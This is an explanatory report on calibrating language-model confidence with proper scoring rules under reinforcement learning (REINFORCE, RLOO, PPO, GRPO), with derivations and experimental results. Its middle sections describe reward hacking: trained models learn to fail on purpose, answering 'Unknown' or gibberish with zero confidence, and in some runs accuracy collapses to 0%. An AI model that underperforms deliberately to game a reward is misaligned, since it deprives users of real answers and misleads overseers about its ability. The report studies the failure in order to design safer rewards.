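# When training with a proper scoring rule fails to give honest confidence in group-relative reinforcement learning

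## What does a proper scoring rule promise, and how does reinforcement learning use it?

A proper scoring rule scores a forecaster's stated probability so that the forecaster does best, on average, by stating the true one. Such rules come from meteorology, where they were used to grade weather forecasts, and economists use them to find out what people expect. More recently, researchers have used them to train large language models by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. The model learns to write a confidence beside each answer, and a scoring rule sets part of the reward.

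The aim is calibration, which means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is correct. When a calibrated model gives answers 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct, so a user who cannot check an answer can still judge how far to rely on it. The mathematics of proper scoring rules is about seventy years old and undisputed. Models trained with these rules can still report badly wrong confidence because of how the training algorithm rescales rewards, which confidence levels the model happens to try, who grades the answers, and how much control the model has over what it is confident about.

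### Paying for honest probabilities

A forecaster reports a probability q for an event that either happens or does not, such as rain tomorrow or an answer turning out correct. The event's true probability is p. A scoring rule assigns a penalty that depends on q and on whether the event happens. Under the definition in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), the rule is proper if no report has a smaller expected penalty than q = p, and strictly proper if every other report has a larger one.

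A rule that is proper but not strictly proper can score honest and dishonest forecasts equally. For example, a rule that deducts one point whenever the forecast falls on the wrong side of one half is proper, but with p = 0.6 it gives reports of 0.51 and 0.99 the same penalty. The linear score, which is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is not proper at all. With p = 0.6, the expected score for a report of q is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1, so a forecaster trying to maximize it should report certainty instead of 60%. The linear score nevertheless remains in common use, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field.

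The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score. Glenn Brier published it in 1950 and, by the account of Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. (John McCarthy, better known for the programming language Lisp, stated the general definition in 1956.) The penalty is the squared gap between q and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The event happens with probability p, at a cost of (1 − q)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − p, at a cost of q². So:

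expected penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term, p(1 − p), comes from the event's own uncertainty and is the same whatever q is reported. The first term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q = p. If p = 0.6, the average loss is 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33 for reporting 0.9.

In six cases out of ten the event happens, and the bold report of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.01, against 0.16 for the honest report of 0.6. In the other four cases the penalties are 0.81 and 0.36. Over ten rounds, the honest report does worse by 0.15 six times and better by 0.45 four times, which leaves it ahead by an average of 0.09 a round. The guarantee that honesty scores best on average therefore depends on the relative sizes of the rarer large penalties and the frequent small ones, and a procedure that shrinks the large ones more than the small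 ones can reverse it.

The log score, the other standard rule, charges minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is strictly proper too: with p = 0.6 the honest report costs 0.67 on average and a report of 0.9 costs 0.98. The two rules agree on the best report and differ at the extremes. If the event fails to happen after a forecast of 0.99, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the log penalty is 4.6. After a forecast of 1, the Brier penalty is 1 and the log penalty is infinite. (Statisticians now mostly write scores as penalties to minimise, while reinforcement learning works with rewards to maximise. Flipping the sign takes one into the other.)

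When the event is "this answer is correct", p is most useful as the probability given whatever the forecaster can tell apart, since a written answer is already right or wrong and its probability is strictly 1 or 0. Waghmare and Ziegel state the theorem in this form: under a strictly proper rule, the average penalty is lowest when each report equals the probability of the outcome conditional on the available information. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and cannot tell the easy ones from the hard ones. Its best report is 0.6 for every question, which gives an average Brier penalty of 0.24. Now suppose it can sort them into 50 questions that it gets right 90% of the time and 50 that it gets right 30% of the time. Reporting 0.9 and 0.3 cuts the average penalty to 0.15, so the scoring rule rewards knowing more as well as reporting honestly.

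### From a score to an update

A human forecaster can do this algebra and pick q, but a language model in training doesn't. The training algorithm has to push it towards better reports through many small changes.

Most reinforcement learning algorithms used for this training are policy gradient methods. The policy is the model, seen as a probability distribution over responses. Each response consists of reasoning, an answer and a reported confidence. The algorithm samples one or more responses to a question from the policy. A grader, which may be a string match, a program or another model, marks each answer correct or incorrect, and a formula turns that mark and the reported confidence into a reward. The algorithm then subtracts a comparison level, roughly the reward the policy usually earns on such a question, to get the response's advantage. It makes the response more likely if the advantage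 is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a push proportional to the advantage's size.

In symbols, let x be the question, o a response, R(o) its reward, b the comparison level and π(o | x) the probability that the policy produces o. The parameters of the model then move in the direction

average over sampled responses of (R(o) − b) · ∇ log π(o | x)

where ∇ log π(o | x) is the direction that makes o more probable. The derivation in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) rests on one identity: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This turns the gradient of the expected reward, which nobody can compute over all possible texts, into an average over samples, which anyone can estimate. Subtracting b does not tilt the result, provided b does not depend on the response. The probabilities of all responses sum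 to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and a constant times zero drops out. What b does is cut the noise.

The relevant difference between the common algorithms is how they compute the advantage. Here r is the reward of a given response, and a group is the set of responses the algorithm samples for one question.

| Algorithm | Advantage | Source of the comparison level |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | r − b | for example a running average of past rewards |
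| RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) | r − mean of the other rewards in the group | the rest of the group |
| PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) | r − V | a second model, trained to predict the reward |
| GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), original form | (r − group mean) / group standard deviation | the whole group |
| GRPO, mean-centred | r − group mean | the whole group |

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* for using the simpler REINFORCE and RLOO in language models. They reasoned that the whole response can be treated as a single action because the reward arrives only when the text is complete. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which replaces PPO's second model with the mean reward of a large group of responses (64 per question in that work). GRPO also divides each reward's difference from that mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards,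 a step this report calls standard-deviation normalization.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) classifies these formulas by whether they give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected reward. RLOO does, as does the PPO variant it studies. Mean-centred GRPO gives the RLOO advantage times (G − 1)/G for a group of G responses, because each response is included in the mean it is compared with. In a group of four, every advantage is three quarters of its RLOO value, which a larger step size can offset. Original GRPO is biased, and changing the step size does not correct the bias. PPO and GRPO also limit how far one batch can move the policy, but this limit did not harm calibration in the paper's experiments.

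### The combined reward and a group of four

The usual reward for training models to reason is one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. It treats a lucky guess and a solid derivation alike, and the models it produces tend to be overconfident. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty on the reported confidence and called the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Their combined reward is

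1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

The point awarded for a correct answer does not depend on q, so for any given answer the best report is still q = p. Damani and colleagues also proved that the reward favours the answer most likely to be correct.

To illustrate the update, suppose the model answers one question four times and gets two answers right and two wrong. In each pair, it reports a confidence of 0.9 for one answer and 0.6 for the other. The mean reward for the group is 0.165.

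| Response | Reward | Advantage (reward − 0.165) |
|---|---|---|
| correct, 0.9 | 0.99 | +0.825 |
| correct, 0.6 | 0.84 | +0.675 |
| wrong, 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.975 |
| wrong, 0.6 | −0.36 | −0.525 |

The advantages of the two responses with confidence 0.9 sum to −0.15, and those of the two with 0.6 sum to +0.15, so the mean-centred update shifts probability from 0.9 towards 0.6. This is the right direction, since the model is correct half the time here and 0.6 is closer to 0.5. The update would favour 0.9 over 0.6 only for a question that the model gets right more than 75% of the time.

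The signal about confidence is weak, however. Summed by correctness, the same advantages are +1.5 and −1.5, ten times as large. This group therefore mostly trains the model to answer correctly, and it takes many groups to distinguish the confidence signal from chance. The group also gives no direct credit to 0.5, the best report, because no response contained it.

### Does it work?

The experiments repeatedly use two measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins, usually ten, by reported confidence. It is the average gap between a bin's mean confidence and its share of correct answers, with each bin weighted by its number of answers, so zero is perfect. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer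 has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The 100 questions from before show that ECE and AUROC measure different things. A model that reports 0.6 on all of them has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5, so it is perfectly calibrated but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to trust. Reporting 0.9 on the easy half and 0.3 on the hard half keeps the ECE at 0 and raises the AUROC to 0.81. Reporting 1.0 and 0.5 instead leaves the AUROC at 0.81 because the order has not changed, but the gaps between confidence and accuracy are now 0.1 and 0.2, which makes the ECE 0.15.

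Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, using GRPO with 32 responses per question and no standard-deviation normalization. One run used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, they deleted one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Another run used 15,000 mathematics problems, all with numerical answers so that the grader would make few mistakes. They trained the comparison model from the same starting point but rewarded it only for correctness, and it stated its confidence only when prompted afterwards.

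| Test questions | Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | combined | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | combined | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

These are large gains in calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, and most of the improvement comes from the reward. RLCR also has the model analyze its own uncertainty before giving a confidence, but asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's confidences on HotpotQA spread over the whole range, so it did not simply learn to repeat its average accuracy. The comparison model put nearly all of its confidences between 0.9 and 1.

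The results for discrimination are weaker. On mathematics, a separate classifier trained to predict whether the comparison model's answers were correct matched RLCR's ECE and had a clearly higher AUROC (0.78 versus 0.67), but it required training and running a second large model. The gain also varies with the starting model. On HotpotQA, the combined reward cut the ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B, and the AUROC reached only 0.58 for both. On types of questions that were not in the training data, calibration improved but was still well short of good.

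Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), an independent group, have since tested the same reward in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They trained three smaller models on HotpotQA and mathematics, again without standard-deviation normalization. On the mathematics set BigMath, training Qwen2.5-3B with the combined reward left it well calibrated, while training it with the reward for correctness alone produced the most overconfident of the versions they compared. Accuracy mostly fell slightly, from 65.7% to 65.0% on HotpotQA and by one to two points on a harder mathematics set. The method can therefore work, at least for small models on questions with short, checkable answers.

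### What the guarantee assumes

Brier's algebra applies to a forecaster who picks the report with the best expected score. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) makes explicit that classical scoring rules assume such an expected-utility maximiser. In training, the optimizer must therefore reach the maximum of expected reward, or come close, by following noisy estimates of its gradient. Original GRPO follows the gradient of a different quantity, so it isn't guaranteed to get there however long it runs. RLCR and the runs by Tan and colleagues both left out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, so their success is evidence for the combined reward with a mean-centred update but gives little evidence about GRPO in its original form.

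The forecaster must also be free to report any number. A coarse scale does little damage. Tan and colleagues show that if the model may write only whole percentages, the best report under a suitable reward is one of the two nearest to the true probability. The model's habit of favoring certain numbers is a bigger obstacle. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this kind of training learns only from the confidences that the model samples. In the group of four, 0.5 was permitted, but the model never sampled it.

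The algebra also assumes that the outcome is whether the answer is correct, but the reward depends on the grader's verdict. If the grader sometimes rejects correct answers or passes wrong ones, the best report is the probability that it marks the answer correct, which I will call the acceptance probability. This can differ from the probability that the answer is correct. Tan and colleagues list this grading noise as the first limitation of their work.

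Finally, the event must be fixed before the forecaster gives a forecast. Weather forecasters can't influence the rain, but a language model writes both the answer and the confidence, so it influences the event it is scored on. If its answer is certain to be wrong, whether the answer is correct is very easy to forecast.

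## Will the model answer wrongly on purpose to be right about its confidence?

If a language model writes "Unknown", or gibberish, and reports a confidence of 0, its Brier penalty is 0, which is the best possible score. An honest attempt at a hard question scores worse on average, however accurately the model reports its confidence. So a model rewarded only for calibration does best by failing every question that it isn't certain to get right.

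Training makes high-scoring responses more common, and wrong answers with zero confidence score highly, so the model can learn to give them without any intention to fail. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) calls it the "calibrated but wrong" shortcut.

### When failing pays better than trying

Suppose the model reports its true chance of success, so that q = p. Its average Brier penalty is then p(1 − p), the part that comes from the event's own uncertainty. The best expected reward for a real attempt is therefore:

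- −p(1 − p) if the reward is the Brier score alone
- p − p(1 − p) = p² under the combined reward
- p − 2p(1 − p) = −p + 2p² if the Brier penalty counts double

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0 in all three cases. Trying to answer correctly is worse under the Brier score alone for every p between 0 and 1, and always better under the combined reward. With the doubled penalty, trying is better only when p is above 0.5. The table adds a fourth reward, one point for a correct answer minus the log penalty, for which this threshold is about 0.65.

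| Chance of success | Brier alone | Combined reward | Doubled Brier penalty | One point minus log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Suppose the penalty is doubled and a question has p = 0.4. With an honest confidence report, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.28 and a wrong one gets −0.32, for an average of −0.08. If one response in the group is "Unknown" with zero confidence, it gets 0. This is usually above the group's mean, so the response gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely.

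When the break-even point is in the middle of the range, training gives the model an incentive to give up on hard questions but keep trying on easy ones. Tan and colleagues warn that accuracy over the whole dataset can even rise during such a run, which would hide the problem from anyone watching only the average.

### Why the bonus works with the Brier score and not with the log score

Damani and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that their combined reward favours both honest confidence and the answer most likely to be correct. A fixed bonus of any size for correct answers keeps the confidence honest, but only a large enough bonus gives the likelier answer a higher expected reward.

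Let λ be the bonus for a correct answer, S(q, 1) the penalty when the answer is correct and S(q, 0) the penalty when it is wrong. The best expected reward is

W(p) = λp − p·S(p, 1) − (1 − p)·S(p, 0)

To see how W changes with p, note that the report q = p is already the best one, so a tiny shift in the report changes nothing to first order. What remains is the direct effect of being right more often:

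W′(p) = λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]

The bracket is the extra penalty for being right instead of wrong after reporting p. It is positive at low confidence, because being right is then more surprising than being wrong. W never falls as p rises if and only if the bonus is at least as large as this extra penalty at every p. For the Brier score, the bracket is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of one point is just enough. For the log score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which is 4.6 at p = 0.01 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. No finite bonus is large enough for every p, so the theorem extends only to bounded rules.

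Damani and colleagues tested the difference on a toy task. Each problem has five options with unknown probabilities. The model sees zero to five random draws, then predicts the next one and states its confidence. If it is very unsure, it may instead answer −1, which is never right, with confidence 0. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 such problems, once with the Brier penalty and once with the log penalty. Both runs gave a one-point bonus for a correct prediction.

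The model trained with the log penalty soon answered −1 with confidence 0 on nearly every problem. Its accuracy was 0%, but its ECE was a perfect 0.00. The model trained with the Brier penalty kept making predictions and got 34.4% right, with an ECE of 0.02. This fits the algebra, since at a success rate of 34%, an honest attempt earns an average of about 0.12 under the combined reward and about −0.30 under the log version. However, the prompt describes the shortcut, which makes it easy to find.

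If the reward has no bonus for correct answers, a model can learn to avoid answering even when the prompt doesn't offer that option. In another experiment, the same group took a model they had trained on HotpotQA with a reward for correctness only, and continued training it with the Brier score alone. Accuracy fell from 63% to 0% because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

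### Which pairs of rewards are safe

Adding a fixed bonus to a scoring rule is one way to build a reward. Tan and colleagues consider any pair of functions f(q) and g(q), where f(q) is the reward for a correct answer with reported confidence q and g(q) is the reward for a wrong one. They ask when such a pair makes honest reporting the best policy and also ensures that expected reward always rises with the chance of a correct answer.

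For a question with chance of success p, the expected reward is p·f(q) + (1 − p)·g(q). If honesty is best, the slope of this expression in q must be zero at q = p, whatever p is. That gives p·f′(p) + (1 − p)·g′(p) = 0, which ties the two functions together:

f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q

If h(q) is the common value of the two sides, the slope of the expected reward is (q − p)·h(q). When h is negative everywhere, the expected reward rises as q approaches p from below and falls once q passes it, so the rule is strictly proper. The size of h(q) determines how strongly the reward pushes a report of q towards p. For the combined reward, h is −2 at every confidence. For a reward based on correctness alone, h is 0, so there is no push.

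The model must also have an incentive to be right. The best expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). Because f rises with confidence and g falls, this difference is smallest as confidence approaches 0, so checking it there is enough. The full theorem is that a pair is safe, in the weak sense that failing on purpose never gives a higher expected reward than trying, exactly when h exists, h is never positive, and f is at least as large as g as q approaches 0. If h is strictly negative, failing on purpose always gives a lower expected reward than trying.

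When confidence is almost zero, a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. The combined reward just meets this condition, since both answers earn 0. The doubled penalty fails it, since the correct answer earns −1 and the wrong one earns 0. The log penalty also fails, since the correct answer earns minus infinity.

The condition also requires a limit only on the penalty for being right with low confidence, so the rule as a whole can be unbounded. For example, Tan and colleagues include a reward they call the Brier-log hybrid, with f(q) = q and g(q) = q + ln(1 − q). Its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches certainty, but the pair is safe because f − g = −ln(1 − q) is never negative.

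*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) arrives at the combined reward in a more intuitive way. Suppose a model takes many quizzes in which abstaining scores 0 and wrong answers lose points. Each quiz has a different deduction, so each has its own confidence threshold, and answering is worthwhile only above it. A model that reports confidence q answers the quizzes with thresholds below q and abstains from the rest. Its score averaged evenly over all thresholds, suitably scaled, is the combined reward. A model that gives a wrong answer with zero confidence therefore abstains from every quiz and scores 0. Tan and colleagues prove that, up to constants, every safe pair is a weighted average of this kind.

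### What the models did

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with each of these rewards. The most informative dataset is their modified HotpotQA, which sorts questions into easy (both necessary paragraphs are present), medium (one is missing) and hard (both are missing). The table gives accuracy after training.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
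| Combined | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| One point minus log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier or log score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy collapsed on this and every other dataset when the score had no bonus. As the algebra predicts, the doubled penalty also lowered accuracy, by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, compared with training for correctness. Late in training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0.

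The damaged models look better than the healthy one on the usual measures of confidence. Over the whole modified test set, the doubled penalty gave an ECE of 0.04 and an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.06 and 0.75 for the combined reward. The log penalty gave an AUROC of 0.97 at an accuracy of 9.5%. Answers where the model made no real attempt are easy to tell from real attempts, so they raise the AUROC, and their zero confidence is correct. Calibration results are therefore of little use when accuracy isn't reported with them.

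The incentive to answer wrongly didn't always cause accuracy to collapse. On BigMath, Qwen2.5-3B reached 67.1% accuracy with the doubled penalty and 67.4% with correctness alone. Accuracy barely changed even on the hardest third of BigMath, where the model was right less than a third of the time. On the harder DeepMath problems, the same model could reach 42%, but its accuracy fell to 0% with either the doubled penalty or the log penalty plus a bonus. Damani and colleagues found no collapse when they trained on HotpotQA with the log penalty plus a bonus. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the combined reward, and the ECE was 0.07 instead of 0.03.

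Neither group can predict when a model will find the shortcut. Qwen2.5-3B found it on the two datasets where it could reach only about 42% accuracy, but not on the two where it could reach about 66%. This suggests that the average difficulty of the training set matters more than that of individual questions. A model can easily learn to write "Unknown" every time, but to do so only on the hopeless questions, it has to recognise them. In the modified HotpotQA, a missing paragraph is visible in the prompt, which may be why the failure there was selective. One exception to the pattern is Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, which lost about ten points of accuracy on that dataset with the doubled penalty and none with the log penalty, although the log penalty gives a stronger incentive to fail.

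Limiting the range of confidence and giving the log score a small enough weight can make it safe. In these experiments, the lowest confidence the model could report counted as 1/202, which caps the extra log penalty for being right at about 5.3. A one-point bonus for correctness offsets this penalty if the log penalty has a weight of about 0.19 or less. Tan and colleagues tested a weight of 1/ln 202, or 0.188, and accuracy on the modified HotpotQA stayed within half a point of correctness-only training at every difficulty. Runs with a weight of 1 had the same limit on confidence but collapsed on DeepMath, so the limit wasn't enough by itself.

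### The incentive to try is weak on hard questions

The combined reward only just passes the test. The best expected reward is p², so an honest attempt at a question with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward only 0.01 higher than giving up. Such a small difference is hard to detect among noisy rewards.

The theorem also compares only honest reports, and models don't start out honest. If a model reports confidence q and its chance of success is p, the expected combined reward is 2pq − q², which is negative when q is more than 2p. Such an overconfident attempt scores worse than "Unknown" with zero confidence, even under a safe reward. Lowering the confidence would get a higher reward than switching to "Unknown", but early in training both are improvements, and the update will reinforce whichever the model happens to sample.

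The data on Qwen3-4B, a slightly larger model, are consistent with this. Before training, its answers to the hard questions in the modified HotpotQA would have earned an average combined reward of −0.23. Tan and colleagues had another language model judge how often it declined to answer these questions. The rate was 27% before training, 6% after training for correctness alone, 25% after training with the combined reward and 53% with the doubled penalty. The combined reward therefore barely changed how often the model declined. Accuracy on those questions was 18.9% after training with the combined reward, compared with 21.3% after training for correctness alone.

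Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wants. The hard questions lack the paragraphs needed to answer them, so "not enough information" is arguably the best reply, though the grader marks it wrong. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should give that reply with full confidence or guess with low confidence. They also show that subtracting suitable constants from f and g makes abstaining the better choice below a chosen level of confidence, while keeping reports honest above it. A cruder option is to reward "I don't know" directly. When Damani and colleagues gave half a point for it, the model's confidence remained poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.31, because the model learns from such a reward only whether its chance of being right is above or below one half.

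To keep the model trying to answer correctly, we can widen the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of models that use tools such as web search, raises the same concern about the missing margin and tries giving the Brier penalty a weight of one third. A correct answer then earns at least two thirds of a point, and an honest attempt at p = 0.1 earns 0.07 on average instead of 0.01. The smaller weight also weakens the signal about confidence, which was already small next to the signal about correctness. The paper's other proposal guarantees at least one point for a correct answer and at most zero for a wrong one, with separate weights for the two calibration terms. With separate weights, the rule stays proper only if the slopes of f and g still satisfy the equation that defines h.

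*Scaling with Confidence* uses a coarser reward. It gives one point for a correct answer, then adds β points when confidence and correctness agree (high and right, or low and wrong) and subtracts β when they don't. A deliberate error with low confidence therefore earns β. By the same algebra as before, an honest attempt at a hard question earns more on average only if β is below one half. As a further safeguard, the method adds points when the model solves a question it used to get wrong every time and deducts points when it fails one it used to get right every time.

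The problem can also occur when confidence is inferred from the model's answers instead of stated by the model. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) measures confidence by how far the sampled answers agree with one another. When most answers are wrong, a calibration reward on this measure is highest if the answers all differ, because the model then appears suitably unsure. This reward gives the model no incentive to switch to a correct answer. The paper therefore adds a separate reward for correctness and gives it more weight than calibration early in training, when correct answers are rare.

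### Safe rules that lean towards over- or underconfidence

All strictly proper rules have the same best report, so the choice between them makes no difference at the optimum. Training usually stops short of the optimum, and then the size of the penalty for each kind of mistake matters. Tan and colleagues arrange safe rewards along a spectrum. The spectrum starts with the reward for correctness alone, which ignores confidence. Rules that penalize overconfidence less than underconfidence of the same size come next. The combined reward, in the middle, penalizes both equally, since the penalty for any misreport is (q − p)². Rules that penalize overconfidence more come after it, ending with the Brier-log hybrid.

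The next table shows the average penalty for reporting 0.8 or 0.4 when the true chance is 0.6. It also shows how far Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence exceeded its accuracy after training, in percentage points. The number in a name is a parameter that makes the lean stronger.

| Reward | Cost of reporting 0.8 | Cost of reporting 0.4 | Excess confidence, BigMath | Excess confidence, modified HotpotQA |
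|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 31.7 | 54.7 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Combined | 0.040 | 0.040 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.065 | 0.043 | −4.2 | 5.7 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.077 | 0.038 | 0.5 | 4.6 |

Excess confidence broadly declines down the table, as the theory predicts, but not steadily. Overconfidence-4 gave the smallest excess on the modified HotpotQA, and on that dataset even the rules that penalize overconfidence more heavily left the model somewhat overconfident. The rules also differ in the size of their penalties as well as in which direction of error they penalize more, so the two effects are hard to separate. Overconfidence-1000 penalizes any misreport so lightly that the model may have stayed overconfident mainly because it started that way.

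The starting point matters because untrained models tend to report a confidence of around 0.9, where the size of h is about 0.9 for Overconfidence-4, 2 for the combined reward and 10 for the hybrid. If the true chance is below 0.9, the hybrid pushes the reported confidence down five times as hard as the combined reward does. That could help when training time is limited.

The hybrid may also reduce accuracy. On DeepMath, Qwen2.5-3B got 26.4% of problems right after training with the hybrid, compared with 40.6% after training with the combined reward, even though the theorem rules out any gain from failing on purpose. When success is unlikely, the hybrid's best expected reward is only about half that of the combined reward, which further weakens an already weak incentive to try. Qwen3-4B showed no such loss on the same problems, although badly formatted responses make its results there hard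 to compare.

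## Why does dividing by the group's standard deviation make forecasts overconfident?

When trained with GRPO in its original form, a model that forecasts the news or the result of an experiment can learn to report near-certainty about almost everything, even if it is trained with a proper scoring rule. The scoring rule should teach it honest probabilities, because the model can't influence the event and so can't improve its score by failing on purpose.

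All responses in a group forecast the same event, so they are scored against the same outcome. When that outcome contradicts a confident forecast, the rewards in the group are far apart and their standard deviation is large. When it confirms the forecast, the rewards are close together and the standard deviation is small. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes the model overconfident, because it shrinks the training updates when confident forecasts are wrong and enlarges them when they are right.

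### Two forecasts of one event

In the earlier example, the event had a true probability of 0.6 and the reports were 0.9 and 0.6. Here those two reports form a group, and the reward is minus the Brier penalty.

| | Event happens (60%) | Event doesn't happen (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for reporting 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.33 |
| Reward for reporting 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.24 |
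| Mean-centred advantage of 0.9 | +0.075 | −0.225 | −0.045 |
| Standard deviation of the two rewards | 0.075 | 0.225 | |
| Advantage of 0.9 after division | +1 | −1 | +0.2 |

The mean-centred update makes 0.9 less likely on average, as it should, because the loss is rarer than the gain but three times as large. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the loss and the gain the same size. Because the gain is more frequent, the update now makes 0.9 more likely on average.

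*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when a group has two responses, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of their difference in reward. The choice of scoring rule then makes no difference, as long as the response reporting the higher probability scores better when the event happens and worse when it doesn't. If the event has probability p, that response's average advantage is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive whenever the event is more likely than not. A model that is 51% sure should report 0.51, but this update pushes its report towards 1.

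### The expected update in larger groups

Bereket and Leskovec derived the general case. Let r(q, 1) be the reward for reporting q when the event happens and r(q, 0) the reward when it doesn't. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the averages of these rewards over the reports that the model currently gives. The true advantage of reporting q is

p·[r(q, 1) − μ₁] + (1 − p)·[r(q, 0) − μ₀]

Subtracting the group's mean gives this quantity times (G − 1)/G on average, as noted earlier. With the division, the average is approximately

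p/(σ₁ + ε)·[r(q, 1) − μ₁] + (1 − p)/(σ₀ + ε)·[r(q, 0) − μ₀]

Here σ₁ is the typical standard deviation of the group's rewards when the event happens, and σ₀ is the typical standard deviation when it doesn't. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

If we ignore ε, this expression is a positive multiple of the true advantage for an event with a different probability. That event's odds are the true odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by σ₀/σ₁. I will call its probability the target, because a proper scoring rule now rewards the model most for reporting that value instead of p.

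If σ₁ and σ₀ are equal, the target is p, so the division does not make forecasts overconfident. They are roughly equal when the model's reports are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Bereket and Leskovec simulated groups of 1,000 reports on an event with p = 0.7 and found that the division hardly distorted the advantages when the reports were spread this way. When the reports were concentrated around 0.7, the division exaggerated the advantage of reporting more than 0.7, and it did so even more when they were concentrated near 1. The pattern was the same for the log score and the Brier score.

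### How the error feeds on itself

Bereket and Leskovec estimated σ₁ and σ₀ by simulation. When reports lie close together, a short calculation from their formula gives the ratio directly, though their paper does not include this calculation.

Suppose the reports cluster narrowly around m, with a standard deviation of s. Write f(q) for r(q, 1) and g(q) for r(q, 0). Strict propriety ties their slopes together through the equation from the previous section, f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q = h(q). A small change in a report near m therefore changes the reward at a rate of |h(m)|·(1 − m) if the event happens and |h(m)|·m if it doesn't. Multiplying by s gives the two standard deviations:

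σ₁ ≈ |h(m)|·(1 − m)·s and σ₀ ≈ |h(m)|·m·s

Both h and s drop out of the ratio, so σ₁/σ₀ = (1 − m)/m for every smooth, strictly proper rule. This gives:

target odds = p/(1 − p) × m/(1 − m)

Multiplying odds this way is the correct way to combine two independent pieces of evidence. So dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as counting the model's current forecast as new evidence for itself.

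If p = 0.7 and the model already reports 0.7, the true odds are 2.33 to 1, but the target odds are 2.33 × 2.33, or 5.44 to 1, which is a probability of 0.845. Training therefore pushes the reports above 0.7, and the target rises as they do.

| Reports cluster around | Target when the true probability is 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.845 |
| 0.845 | 0.927 |
| 0.927 | 0.967 |

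The target is above m when p is above one half, and below m when p is below one half. Reports should therefore drift to the highest available value for events that are more likely than not, and to the lowest for events that are less likely than not. There is no push in either direction when p = 0.5. Since reports end up on the correct side of one half, a test that checks only whether the likelier outcome got more than 50% will not reveal the overconfidence.

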